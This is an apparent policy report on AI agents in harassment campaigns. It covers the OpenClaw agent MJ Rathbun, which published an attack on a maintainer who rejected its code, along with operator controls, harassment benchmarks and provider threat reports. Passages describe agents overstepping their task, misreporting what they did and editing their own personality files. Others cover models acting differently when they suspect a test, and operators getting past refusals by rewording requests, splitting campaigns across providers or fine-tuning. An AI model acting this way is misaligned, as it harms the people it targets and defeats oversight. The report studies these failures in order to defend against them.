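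One agent carried out this attack, and nobody has shown that it recruited others or belonged to a coordinated campaign. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. His estimate is one person's impression, but it suggests that an agent's accusation can persuade people who read only the agent's version.

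### Who chose the target

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval. Shambaugh found that its account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours in. Its long posts followed one another too quickly for a person to have researched and written them, and they contained obvious factual errors. They also read like a model's writing, whereas the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and a different type of apostrophe. The apology and the lack of further attacks would be unusual for someone who wanted to cause trouble.

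Shambaugh put the chance that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%. The operator could have invented both the statement and the personality file, and could have sent the agent messages at any time during those 59 hours. A cryptocurrency named after the agent appeared within two hours of the story taking off on the forum Hacker News, which suggests a possible profit motive, though Shambaugh suspects outsiders created it. He gave the remaining 5% to a person posing as an AI agent. No agent was known to have made such an attack before, and people had often posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

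Others were less sure that the agent had acted by itself. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, thought an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but pointed out that its owner could easily prompt it to do so while staying in full control. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) argued that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* (2026) uses the word "allegedly".

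It is reasonable to doubt that the agent acted on its own. Most of Shambaugh's evidence shows that software wrote and posted the text, which makes a human impostor unlikely, but an agent following an order would have left the same traces. The evidence that there was no order is mainly the operator's word, the apology and the absence of other attacks, and none of these is strong. The operator's denial even includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", probably with a "not" missing.

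A laboratory test gives another reason for doubt. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents that had email, chat and control of their own computers. The agents very rarely took initiative, and one kept asking for instructions even though its owner had told it to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may explain part of this. MJ Rathbun also seems to have reported back to its operator, but the operator kept telling it not to ask.

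Good default settings can protect the public from a careless operator, but a hostile one will switch off any control he can. Stopping him takes a platform, a provider or the law.

### Permission to publish

A model may not follow an instruction in its personality file. A permission still works in that case, because the surrounding software blocks any action the permission doesn't allow. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a guide to its controls on commands, describes five modes.

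| Mode | What happens when the agent tries to run a command |
|---|---|
| Deny | OpenClaw blocks it |
| Allowlist | OpenClaw runs it only if the operator has listed it |
| Ask | OpenClaw runs listed commands and asks a person about others |
| Auto | OpenClaw runs listed commands and sends others to an automatic reviewer, then to a person if necessary |
| Full | OpenClaw runs it without asking |

In May 2026, OpenClaw's guide described running commands without approval as the default "unless you tighten it explicitly". That sentence was gone by July. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* now recommends auto mode for coding agents, so that a person doesn't have to approve every unlisted command. Kilo's *Exec Approvals* describes a hosted version of OpenClaw that denies every command until the operator lists some as allowed. Other tools also enforce permissions in code. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming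 agent, a deny rule applies even in the mode that skips other checks.

The operator would have had to set these modes carefully to stop MJ Rathbun. It published the attack with `git push`, the command that programmers use to upload code, and announced it with `gh pr comment`, which posts a comment on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. An agent that contributes code needs `git push` for its ordinary work, and MJ Rathbun's blog was also on GitHub. If the operator had put `git push` on the allowlist without further limits, the agent could still have published the attack. A control on network connections would have had the same weakness. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Lets a Human Operator Approve Every Network Request* (2026) describes software that holds an agent's connection to any unlisted site until a person approves it, but a coding agent's operator would already have listed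 GitHub.

The operator therefore has to set permissions separately for each place and kind of action. An operator could give the agent a password that lets it upload code to its own copy of a project but not change a website or post comments. With only that password, MJ Rathbun could not have published the attack on its blog. But a maintainer who asks about the code would have to wait for a person to reply. MJ Rathbun's operator wanted a blog and automatic replies, so a complete ban on posting would have defeated much of the experiment's purpose.

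### Human approval for posts about people

An operator who wants the agent to publish can ask to see only its posts about named people. If an agent writes 100 public messages a day and each takes a minute to check, reading them all would take an hour and forty minutes, which few people would keep up. If five of them are about named people, reading those takes five minutes.

The software then has to recognise those five. A search for names would flag nearly everything on GitHub, where most replies address someone, and would miss posts that identify a person without a name, such as "the maintainer who rejected my code". The agent's own behaviour might be a more practical trigger. MJ Rathbun looked up Shambaugh's profile and contribution history before it wrote about him. The software could hold any post, whatever its tone, that follows a search for information about a person. This would also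 delay some harmless posts, such as a thank-you note that mentions someone's earlier work.

The person approving a post needs to see its full text and where it will appear. OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact command, so the agent can't get approval for one command and run another. But the command `git push` doesn't contain the article it uploads. An operator who had approved it dozens of times for code would have little reason to look closely, and might already have chosen to always allow it.

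If OpenClaw needs approval and can't reach anyone to ask, it blocks the command by default, which is a good default. But MJ Rathbun's operator was reachable and claims not to have read the attack article before it was published. A prompt showing the article might have made the operator stop it, or the operator might have given the usual reply, "you respond, dont ask me." An operator who replies that way is likely to turn approvals off.

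An automatic reviewer requires less of the operator's attention. Anthropic says the one in Claude Code blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. A public attack on a stranger fits that description fairly well. But operators can list sites they trust so that routine work isn't blocked, and a coding agent's operator would probably list its own GitHub pages. A reviewer that looks for dangerous commands may also allow the agent to upload a text file containing the attack.

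### Counting messages per target

None of these permissions limits how often an agent can contact the same person. Without a limit, agents can post very quickly. *Form Without Function* (2026) found an agent on Moltbook that had taken 58,995 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart.

A limit on each agent is easy to set but does little against an operator who runs many agents. If 100 agents may each send three messages to a teacher, she can receive 300. The limit's effect depends on whether the software counts messages for each agent separately or for all of an operator's agents together.

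| Limit | Most messages one operator's 100 agents can send her in a day |
|---|---|
| Each agent may send three messages to any one person | 300 |
| All the agents together may send 300 messages | 300 |
| All the agents together may send three messages to any one person | 3 |

Only a limit on the combined number of messages one operator's agents can send to a person protects that person. The operator also needs a limit on total messages to everyone, because otherwise its agents could send three messages to each of 10,000 people.

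One operator can control many agents. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people owned all of Moltbook's agents, roughly 88 each, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). If each agent could send a person three messages, the average owner could send that person 264. One researcher also showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts, because Moltbook didn't limit registrations. Per-account limits are ineffective when an operator can create unlimited accounts.

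To enforce a joint limit, the operator can route every agent's posts through one program that holds the passwords and keeps the count. It should count public posts that name the target as well as direct messages, and treat her username, email address and real name as the same person. It should also count messages about her to her employer or relatives. The program will miss some of these, particularly if the agents use nicknames. Only the platform can count messages across operators, and 100 operators who each stay within the limit can still send her 300 messages.

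Strict message limits would hinder honest work. A customer with a broken boiler may exchange 20 messages with a support agent and want all of them. The count could therefore reset whenever the recipient asks the agent something. If the recipient tells it to stop, the limit should fall to zero.

A limit of three would hardly have affected MJ Rathbun. It published the attack, posted a comment with the wrong link, deleted that comment and posted a corrected one. A strict count would have stopped it before *Two Hours of War*, but the attack was already public by then. The limit might also have blocked the apology, so corrections need an exemption. A rule that an agent may not write about someone who has just refused its work would have stopped the attack, but it would also stop an agent from reporting an unfair refusal.

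### One disclosed identity per agent

An agent should post under one name and state that it is an AI. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, does this for its own agents. Its *OpenClaw AI Agents* lists each agent with its owner and, in most cases, the model it runs on. The entry for an agent called Mira also records that it began by emailing everyone in the lab until someone told it to stop.

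MJ Rathbun's disclosure that it was an OpenClaw agent didn't prevent the attack. In a sense, it led to the attack, because Shambaugh rejected the code after learning that an agent had written it. The main drawback of relying on voluntary disclosure is that other operators may conclude their agents will do better by pretending to be human.

Disclosure reduced the harm because Shambaugh knew he was reading a program's output rather than the work of an obsessive person who might want to hurt him. Someone who received the same 1,100 words from an apparent human would have more reason to be frightened.

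However, labeling agents as AI doesn't limit how many one operator can run. A hundred agents with the same operator can all truthfully say they are AI and still look like a hundred separate critics, so each profile should also link to the operator's other agents. Even with these links, people can pose as agents, because a false label is easy to write.

### Protected personality and memory files

OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own personality, memory and operating instructions. This helps the agent learn, but its character can also drift without anyone deciding to change it. MJ Rathbun's operator didn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file or changed. The agent may have picked up ideas on Moltbook, where it spent time early on. But the misspelt line "Your a scientific programming God!" looks like a human's work, so Shambaugh thinks a human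 and the agent probably each wrote parts of the file.

To protect such a file, the operator can make it read-only and store it where the agent's user account can't change that setting. Removing the agent's editing tool isn't enough if the agent can still run commands that alter files. Claude Code offers partial protection because, in most modes, it doesn't automatically approve changes to certain protected files. The operator can let the agent add facts to its memory but require approval for any change to its personality. Keeping every earlier version would also show who added a line and when.

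Protection will slow the agent's learning and require the operator to review proposed changes. The agent could still accumulate hostile notes in the memory it is allowed to edit. Protection would have prevented this attack only if the agent's own edits had caused it. If the operator wrote the combative lines, protection would have preserved them.

OpenClaw has made the default wording of its *SOUL.md template* more cautious. In July, the template had a line about being careful with emails, tweets and "anything public". The current version has one about checking before any public action "nobody asked for". MJ Rathbun's file had neither line. The newer one might not have helped, because the operator had asked for blog posts and replies, and the agent could have treated the attack as both a post and a reply. The template still describes the file as "yours to evolve", so an agent could delete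 the warning.

OpenClaw's guide to writing these files lists "maintain professionalism at all times" as a bad rule because it makes an agent bland, but it also warns that the tone should suit public replies. MJ Rathbun's operator did not ask the agent to be professional until after the attack.

### Logs and a traceable operator

Shambaugh had to estimate who chose the target because he could see only the agent's public activity on GitHub. A complete log would include every message from the operator, every scheduled task, the model in use, the commands the agent ran and the version of the personality file it was reading. Such a log wouldn't have stopped the attack but could have shown whether anyone ordered it.

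An agent's own account of what it did can't replace a log. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, an agent promised to reply "silently via email only" while it was posting the reply in a public channel. The operator should store the log where the agent can't change it. Logs contain private conversations, so the operator should restrict who can read them and delete old entries. An operator who directed an attack can destroy the log or produce a false one, unless a third party keeps a copy.

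Some researchers have tried to infer human involvement from timing instead. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. It treated a result below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was following its own schedule, and a result above 1 as a sign of human prompting. But *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may also post irregularly because someone mentioned it, a request failed or its owner closed the laptop. *Form Without Function* examined the timing of 100 very active agents and found that 99 were irregular, although they typically posted every few minutes or faster. Regular timing is better evidence, since a person is unlikely to post on the half-hour for a week. It shows that a program was running, as it did for MJ Rathbun, but not who gave the program its goal.

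Someone under attack also needs to know whom to contact. Shambaugh has called for rules that would let people trace an agent to its operator. The platform could hold the operator's verified name privately and pass on urgent complaints, which would protect operators who have good reason to stay anonymous. Shambaugh also devised a check for anyone who claimed to own MJ Rathbun. The person would send him a secret code and then post it from one of the agent's accounts, which would prove control without revealing a name.

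The agent also needs to verify its owner's identity. In Shapira and colleagues' study, a researcher posing as an agent's owner got it to email its contacts an accusation about a named man. Investigators who assumed the real owner was responsible would have blamed the wrong person.

A traceable operator might have been more careful, and Shambaugh could have asked them on the first day to take the attack down. But registration costs platforms money and creates a list of names that someone might steal. Operators can also register under false names or run their agents on platforms that don't require registration.

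### Stopping the agent and correcting the record

A reliable stop mechanism has to cancel an agent's scheduled tasks and withdraw the passwords it uses to post, because telling the agent to stop isn't enough. If several agents share a task, the mechanism has to stop all of them. In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, an agent declared "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but answered whenever someone new addressed it. OpenClaw also wakes its agents every 30 minutes by default to check for work.

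The operator may be asleep or may not care, so a pause should also happen automatically. For example, the agent could lose permission to post unless the operator renews it each day. MJ Rathbun published its attack eight hours into its run, so a daily check would have come too late to prevent it. The check could have cut short the remaining 51 hours of activity, but this operator left the agent running for six days and would probably have renewed the permission.

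The target could also have a stop button that prevents the agent from contacting or naming them until a person has reviewed the case. This would have given Shambaugh a remedy while the operator was silent. But a landlord could use it to silence an agent that publishes true reports about damp flats, so the pause should be short and the reviewer shouldn't work for either side.

Once an agent has published something false or abusive, a second post is a poor correction. MJ Rathbun's apology left the original article up. The people who sided with the agent had generally followed a link to its blog, so a notice at the top of that article would have reached the readers who most needed it. A correction procedure should require the agent or its operator to add such a notice or remove the text, amend any comments that link to it, and tell the target what has changed. They should also keep a private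 copy of the original as evidence. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account so that a public record would survive.

An agent's correction doesn't change what other people have already copied. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the news site Ars Technica covered the incident in an article containing quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh, then withdrew it. MJ Rathbun's operator could not correct that article. A rule that the agent must correct its errors also requires someone to decide what counts as an error, and an agent that concludes it was the victim of prejudice is a poor judge of that.

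### Anger passed between agents

Agents that read one another's posts could also pick up a grievance, so that many repeat one agent's accusation. The best evidence so far comes from Moltbook. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) covers nearly 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments made there from January to May 2026, each labeled by software as negative, neutral or positive. Negative posts got 1.54 comments on average, 3.6 times as many as neutral ones.

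| Tone of the original | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |

Ben Chaabane and colleagues emphasise that most replies to negative posts were not negative, but the table shows that negative replies were much more common after negative posts than after neutral ones. When the researchers shuffled the replies at random, the share of negative replies to negative originals fell to 19.6%. Some negativity seems to pass from one agent to another, unless both were reacting to the same bad news.

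Negativity didn't spread often enough to keep growing. Negative posts drew 1.54 comments each, and about 30% of those comments were negative, so each negative post would lead to roughly 0.46 negative comments. Comments drew only about 0.13 replies each. A quarrel tends to die out when each angry message leads to fewer than one new one on average. The tone of one day's posts predicted the next day's comments no better than it predicted comments on the same day.

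*MoltNet* (2026) found something similar when it compared Moltbook with Reddit. Anger was much rarer among the agents than among people. Most hostile comments got no reply, and the replies to the rest were mainly neutral.

This is reasonably good evidence that ordinary agents left to talk among themselves don't provoke one another into outrage, but weaker evidence about outrage campaigns. The label "negative" covers both complaints about slow software and attacks on people, and the labelling software agreed with human judgements on only 84% of a test sample. People may also have prompted many of the posts. The main limitation is that most operators hadn't told their agents to pursue a target. Agents with a personality file like MJ Rathbun's, or with orders to join in, could behave very differently. When the researchers left out the most active tenth of agents, the share of negative replies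 to negative originals fell from 29.7% to 23.5%. A few busy agents can therefore affect how quarrelsome a network is, which is another reason to limit posting volume.

Agents can also pass on a judgement about a particular person without sounding angry. In Shapira and colleagues' study, an agent called Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another agent, Mira, agreed. When the two discussed the request, Doug warned that the researcher was trying to manipulate them both, and Mira decided to stop complying with such requests. The warning was sensible, and sharing it made both agents safer. But Mira accepted it largely because Doug said so, and a false accusation could spread in the same way.

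An operator can reduce that risk by treating what other agents write as unconfirmed and keeping it out of the personality file. An agent should have its own evidence before it criticises anyone in public, and another agent's post shouldn't count. Agents can also pick up disputes from one another's private conversations. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) warned in September that agents sharing a gateway, the program that connects them to their models and messages, can now read one another's conversations if they have the relevant tools and the operator hasn't restricted access. Someone running 100 agents on one gateway should restrict access so that the other 99 can't read about one agent's dispute with a maintainer.

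## Testing models and finding campaigns across accounts

A model may fail to follow even a well-written policy, and an agent's permissions may have gaps that its operator missed. A provider can look for these failures by testing a model before release and reviewing customers' requests afterwards. The provider can also use those requests to find a campaign that one person has spread across dozens of accounts.

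### Tests of agents told to do harm

Early safety tests mostly asked a chatbot a harmful question and checked whether it answered. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) instead gave agents whole tasks to carry out. It included ten openly malicious tasks in each of 11 categories, such as harassment and disinformation. Each task came in four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint, for a total of 440. Each required an agent to use two to eight tools, such as a search for X users or an email program. The tools were simulated, so no real person received anything.

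The researchers gave agents partial credit. For example, an agent that had to find someone and email him could earn points for using the right tools in the right order, choosing the right address and writing an email that matched the request. A language model judged only narrow points, such as whether the email was on topic. The researchers also checked all of an agent's messages for refusals, because some agents refused only after using several tools. By then, an agent has already done part of the task, such as looking up where a woman works before declining to write to her employer.

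An agent could score low because it refused a task or because it wasn't able to do it. To tell these apart, the researchers wrote a harmless counterpart to every task and measured how well agents did on those. But they worded the counterparts to avoid refusals, so these can't be used to measure how often a model refuses legitimate requests that look suspicious.

Many leading models carried out openly malicious tasks even when no one tried to trick them. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are long out of date, so that result is only of historical interest, but the scoring method is still useful.

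Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, studied only harassment. They had one agent play a harasser and another play the victim for up to ten turns, starting from invented conversations based on real Instagram and Twitter posts. A language model sorted the harasser's replies into refusals and eight kinds of harassment, including insults, threats, sexual harassment and "flooding". The table shows the results when the researchers gave the harasser only a role and a goal.

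| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment succeeded | 39.4% | 63.8% |
| Refusals | 24.7% | 10.6% |
| Average turns until harassment succeeded | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Insults | 26.6% | 50.6% |
| Sexual harassment | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Flooding | 0% | 0.2% |

Both models are out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. But tests still need long conversations, because one that stopped after the first reply would have caught many of Llama's failures and missed many of Gemini's. In harder versions of the test, which also tried to weaken the safeguards, insults fell from about 41% of first turns to 13% of fifth turns for Llama, but rose from about 48% to 73% for Gemini.

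Both models insulted people far more readily than they sexually harassed them. Padhi and colleagues suggest that companies have focused on preventing the kinds of abuse that carry the greatest legal and reputational risk. Much of a pile-on is ordinary insults, so a model could do well on the most serious categories and still be useful to an organiser. The low figures for flooding are less informative, because the test used a single harasser who took turns with the victim and so had little chance to flood anyone.

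It also relied on automated judges. A language model generally rated the harassment in the invented conversations as less severe than people did, so anyone who uses an automated judge should have people check a sample of its verdicts.

### Results in the 2026 system cards

AI companies publish some of their own test results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic reports separate results for single harmful requests, single harmless requests, long conversations and agents.

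Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, introduced a test of whether an agent can run an influence campaign by itself. According to the summary *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, the agent works on simulated social media platforms, where it faces moderation and opposition. One of the two scenarios is a fake grassroots campaign to suppress voting. Anthropic tested a version of the model that had less training to avoid harm, so the result shows what the model could do if its refusals failed, but not how often it refuses. The November card for Fable and Mythos 5.2, reviewed in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), still has a section on malicious influence campaigns.

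Newer models don't always do better at everything. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests for hacking code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. In July, Claude Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline answers than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's new set of long test conversations about elections. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

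Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the company adds safety instructions to every conversation. Software that connects to the model directly has no such instructions unless the operator writes them. Agents usually connect this way, so an agent may not behave as well as the chatbot with the same name.

These results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after about two months, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The results cover hacking, elections and misuse in general, so anyone who needs to know whether a model will help with a pile-on has to test for that.

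### A test for pile-ons

Before running a test, testers should write down the right response to each request, because it isn't always a refusal. The man who wants his followers to get a shop assistant sacked, for example, should get help with a complaint but not with naming her.

*Helpful to a Fault* makes the case for going beyond single requests: its abstract points out that most existing tests of agent misuse miss the help an agent gives over several turns. A fuller test of a model and the controls around it would have five parts:

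1. **Single requests.** The testers ask for things the policy clearly forbids, such as 200 hostile replies to a named teacher in different voices.
2. **Long conversations.** The user starts with a believable complaint, then wants more messages or harsher ones. The testers record the turn at which the model first gives the wrong response.
3. **Agents with posting tools.** An agent gets simulated tools for searching, posting and sending messages. The testers count how many messages reach each target and what private details the agent looks up. In some runs nobody should ask for an attack. The agent might just have its work rejected, as MJ Rathbun did, so that the testers can see what it does next.
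4. **Split campaigns.** The testers divide a campaign into parts that each look innocent and spread them over several test accounts. They score the campaign as a whole, including whether the provider's monitoring notices it.
5. **Matched legitimate requests.** Every harmful request has a legitimate twin. If one user wants 30 letters to a hospital from invented nurses, another wants 30 letters that real nurses will sign.

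The targets should be fictional, and nothing should leave the simulation. Models can answer the same request differently each time, so the testers should run each request more than once.

### Scoring both kinds of mistake

Suppose a provider is considering a stricter version of its model. It tries 100 harmful cases and 100 legitimate twins in each setting, with these invented results:

| | Harmful cases helped: current model | Harmful cases helped: stricter model | Legitimate cases refused: current model | Legitimate cases refused: stricter model |
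|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 4 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Long conversations | 12 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Agents with posting tools | 18 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Split campaigns | 60 | 55 | 3 | 21 |
| **Total out of 400** | **94** | **69** | **12** | **68** |

The stricter model helps with 25 fewer harmful cases than the current one, but it also refuses 56 more legitimate ones. If the provider published only the harmful cases, the stricter model would look better in every row. The tradeoff is worst for split campaigns, because their parts look like ordinary requests and the model can block few of them without also refusing ordinary users. For these campaigns, the provider would do better to keep the current model's behaviour and look for links between the accounts.

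Equal numbers of harmful and legitimate cases make a test efficient, but real requests are mostly legitimate. If one in 1,000 single requests were harmful, then out of a million requests, the stricter model would help with 10 harmful ones instead of 40, and refuse 119,880 legitimate ones instead of 19,980. That is 3,330 more wrongful refusals for each additional harmful request it stopped. The real number should be lower, because the testers chose legitimate requests that look suspicious, and most real ones don't. The calculation also counts all harmful requests equally, although one might produce a single insult and another 200.

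Small samples can also mislead. With 100 cases per setting, a drop from four failures to one could easily be chance, but a rise from two wrongful refusals to 12 probably isn't. The provider would need to test several hundred single requests before claiming that the stricter model handles them more safely.

Even on a large test, a model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested would score too well, which is one reason for a provider to study real use as well. Anthropic uses software to audit its models and examines their internal activity for signs that they recognise a test. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, the signs were strong enough to connect this awareness with a choice the model made. The audits weren't about harassment in particular. cheema (2026), who quotes these figures from the system card in *Anthropic should measure the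 effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

### What a provider can see

A platform usually first sees a campaign when the posts appear, and by then a language model may have reworded them all. The model's provider may have the request that produced them. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a user in Kenya who asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets on political subjects and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments by ordinary people. A platform would have to infer from the differently worded tweets that they had one author, while Anthropic could see this directly in the request.

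Requests can connect accounts in other ways. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, using the same program to request news stories in fixed batches. An operator working for the United Arab Emirates gave Claude the same instructions in hundreds of sessions. Prompts like these are useful evidence because operators have less reason to disguise them than the posts they publish. A provider can also count how often different accounts ask for messages about the same person, or how many personas one customer has created.

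Each of these signals can have an innocent explanation. A biographer may ask about one person for months, a novelist may invent 30 characters, and a family may share a payment card. A provider should be more suspicious when several signals appear together, for example when three accounts with the same card ask for posts in 40 voices about one head teacher. OpenAI says it looks for patterns in what a user does rather than judging isolated exchanges.

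Once text leaves the provider's service, the provider has to search for it in public like anyone else. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a user with links to the Russian network Rybar who generated seven tweets with a single request. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. It could tell that the tweets had a common source, but only X had the login records that might show who ran the accounts.

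### What providers have exposed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) reports that the commercial service that ran fake political personas with Claude controlled more than 100 social media bots. By September 2026, Anthropic had found larger such services. The table lists five of the nine influence operations in its September report, with Anthropic's own ratings on the Breakout Scale.

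| Operation | What the operators made or ran | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish company, targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site and invented dossiers on an opposition politician | Two |
| French advertising agency, worldwide | About 70 fake news sites with matching X accounts, more than 250 fake commenters and at least 8,913 articles | Two |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, many accusing rival parties and protest leaders | Three |
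| One person in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets praising a minister or attacking opposition politicians | One |
| Operator working for the UAE | About 300 fake influencer accounts, and files on journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament | Three |

The Malaysian operation came closest to an outrage campaign for hire. Its operators used Claude to build the software that ran the fake accounts and to write dossiers containing allegations that Claude's own research found no support for. When Claude objected that one document was material for political defamation, the operators negotiated milder wording and continued. Their dashboard showed millions of likes and views for one official's account, but Anthropic couldn't verify these numbers and found no sign that the campaign had spread to real communities.

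In Kenya, the operator used the same template to promote shops. A company could also use it to turn customers against a rival by changing only the subject.

Some operations attack a publication or a person directly. In a case that OpenAI named "Trolling Stone", accounts in several countries generated comments about Konstantin Rudnev, whom Argentina had arrested as an alleged cult leader. After Rolling Stone Argentina published an unflattering article about him, the operation's accounts commented under the magazine's Facebook and Instagram posts about music, accusing it of bad journalism. Some linked to a rebuttal that a member of the operation had edited with ChatGPT the day before it appeared. Instructions to one participant required every fake account to post 20 times a day.

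The operation's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, comments and shares each. OpenAI still rated the operation at the low end of Category Four, because Argentine news sites had published some of its articles. That rating reflects where the articles appeared, so it doesn't show that many people became angry with Rolling Stone.

### The smear campaign that ChatGPT refused to plan

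The clearest case of a smear against a named person is a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan it, proposing to post negative comments about her, send politicians complaints from invented foreign residents, and accuse her of far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help.

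OpenAI searched for a hashtag mentioned in the report and found it on X, the art site Pixiv, Blogspot and YouTube. The tweets and Pixiv posts typically had no likes or shares. The YouTube videos it found had at most four views each, and the most popular image on Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign. But the removals would also have limited the campaign's audience.

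The user's other reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government. According to one, 300 people worked on such operations in a single province. According to another, the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of the posts (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments.

Some of the operations targeted individual critics. In one case, operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian, and such material did circulate in August 2023. They also claimed to have provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguing with abusive accounts and to have then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted his account by late November 2025, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints were why. A third target reportedly received terrorist images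 by private message while more than 50 fake accounts posted hostile comments.

The user's reports also described dissidents who had posted less or given up. An official reporting to superiors has reason to exaggerate such successes, and other evidence confirms only some of the claims. Still, OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* correctly argues that likes and retweets are the wrong test of this kind of operation, because success meant getting one person to stop posting.

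The material OpenAI found online in this case did not appear to come from its models. The company discovered the harassment by reading the user's status reports, which a monitor looking only for abusive text would have missed.

Refusals can still protect individuals. In June, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", for a different group of users. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, which may have kept some people's names out of the propaganda, but the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. Anthropic rated that operation Category Four because a radio station broadcast its content daily.

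### Campaigns that providers miss

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, without sending requests to a provider. According to the Chinese user's reports, teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 in this way. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but either a tool other than ChatGPT helped with the Takaichi campaign or people did the work themselves. Operators can also alter the models they download. After Padhi and colleagues altered Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate for harassment rose from 63.8% to 96.9%, and the refusal rate fell from 10.6% to 1.1%.

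Model providers can still catch some operations through monitoring, even though open-weight models are available. The two Chinese operations in OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT to criticise American technology policy when they could have used capable Chinese models. OpenAI couldn't say why they chose ChatGPT, but convenience may be part of the reason. An operation that runs its own model still has to post somewhere, so platforms can look for coordination among its accounts.

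Other operators divide their work between AI companies. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write about 1,500 image descriptions, probably for another company's image generator. A Russian operator who used ChatGPT for articles about Africa also asked it for prompts for Google's Gemini. The matplotlib agent's operator switched providers too. If an organiser gets 50 replies about a teacher from each of four companies' models, each company sees only 50 of the 200.

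Monitoring also requires companies to keep and sometimes read private conversations. With Mythos 5, Fable 5 and later models at least as capable, Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days to help it manage malicious use, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Thirty days is long enough to connect the requests behind most pile-ons, but not those behind a persona built over a year. Keeping data longer would let companies catch more campaigns, but it would also leave more conversations that could be stolen or subpoenaed.

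Searching for campaigns across accounts could flag many innocent people. Suppose a provider has ten million customers, of whom 1,000 run campaigns, and its software flags 90% of those and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 people who run campaigns and about 10,000 who don't. Some of the 10,000 would be journalists, lawyers or victims of harassment, and staff have particularly good reason not to read their conversations. To reduce the intrusion, the provider could first have software compare counts, payment details and repeated instructions, and let staff open conversations only when several of these suggest a campaign.

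Published cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical misuse. Many of the operators were careless. The Bangladeshi operator, for example, named his program "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Someone who asks for a few believable complaints at a time and never mentions a campaign is much less likely to appear in a threat report.

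Most of the operations in these reports reached few real people, but this may understate the impact of such campaigns, because providers stopped some before they had built an audience and may have missed more successful ones. The reports are good evidence that people use commercial models to run fake crowds and smear named opponents, but not of how common this is or how often it works. The companies that publish them also have an interest in showing that their safeguards catch offenders.

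Banned operators may come back. OpenAI's June 2025 report has a separate chapter on STORM-2035, an operation that had returned after earlier action against it. Anthropic expected the Bangladeshi operator to open new accounts, so it built detectors for his methods instead of relying on the ban.

### How companies share leads

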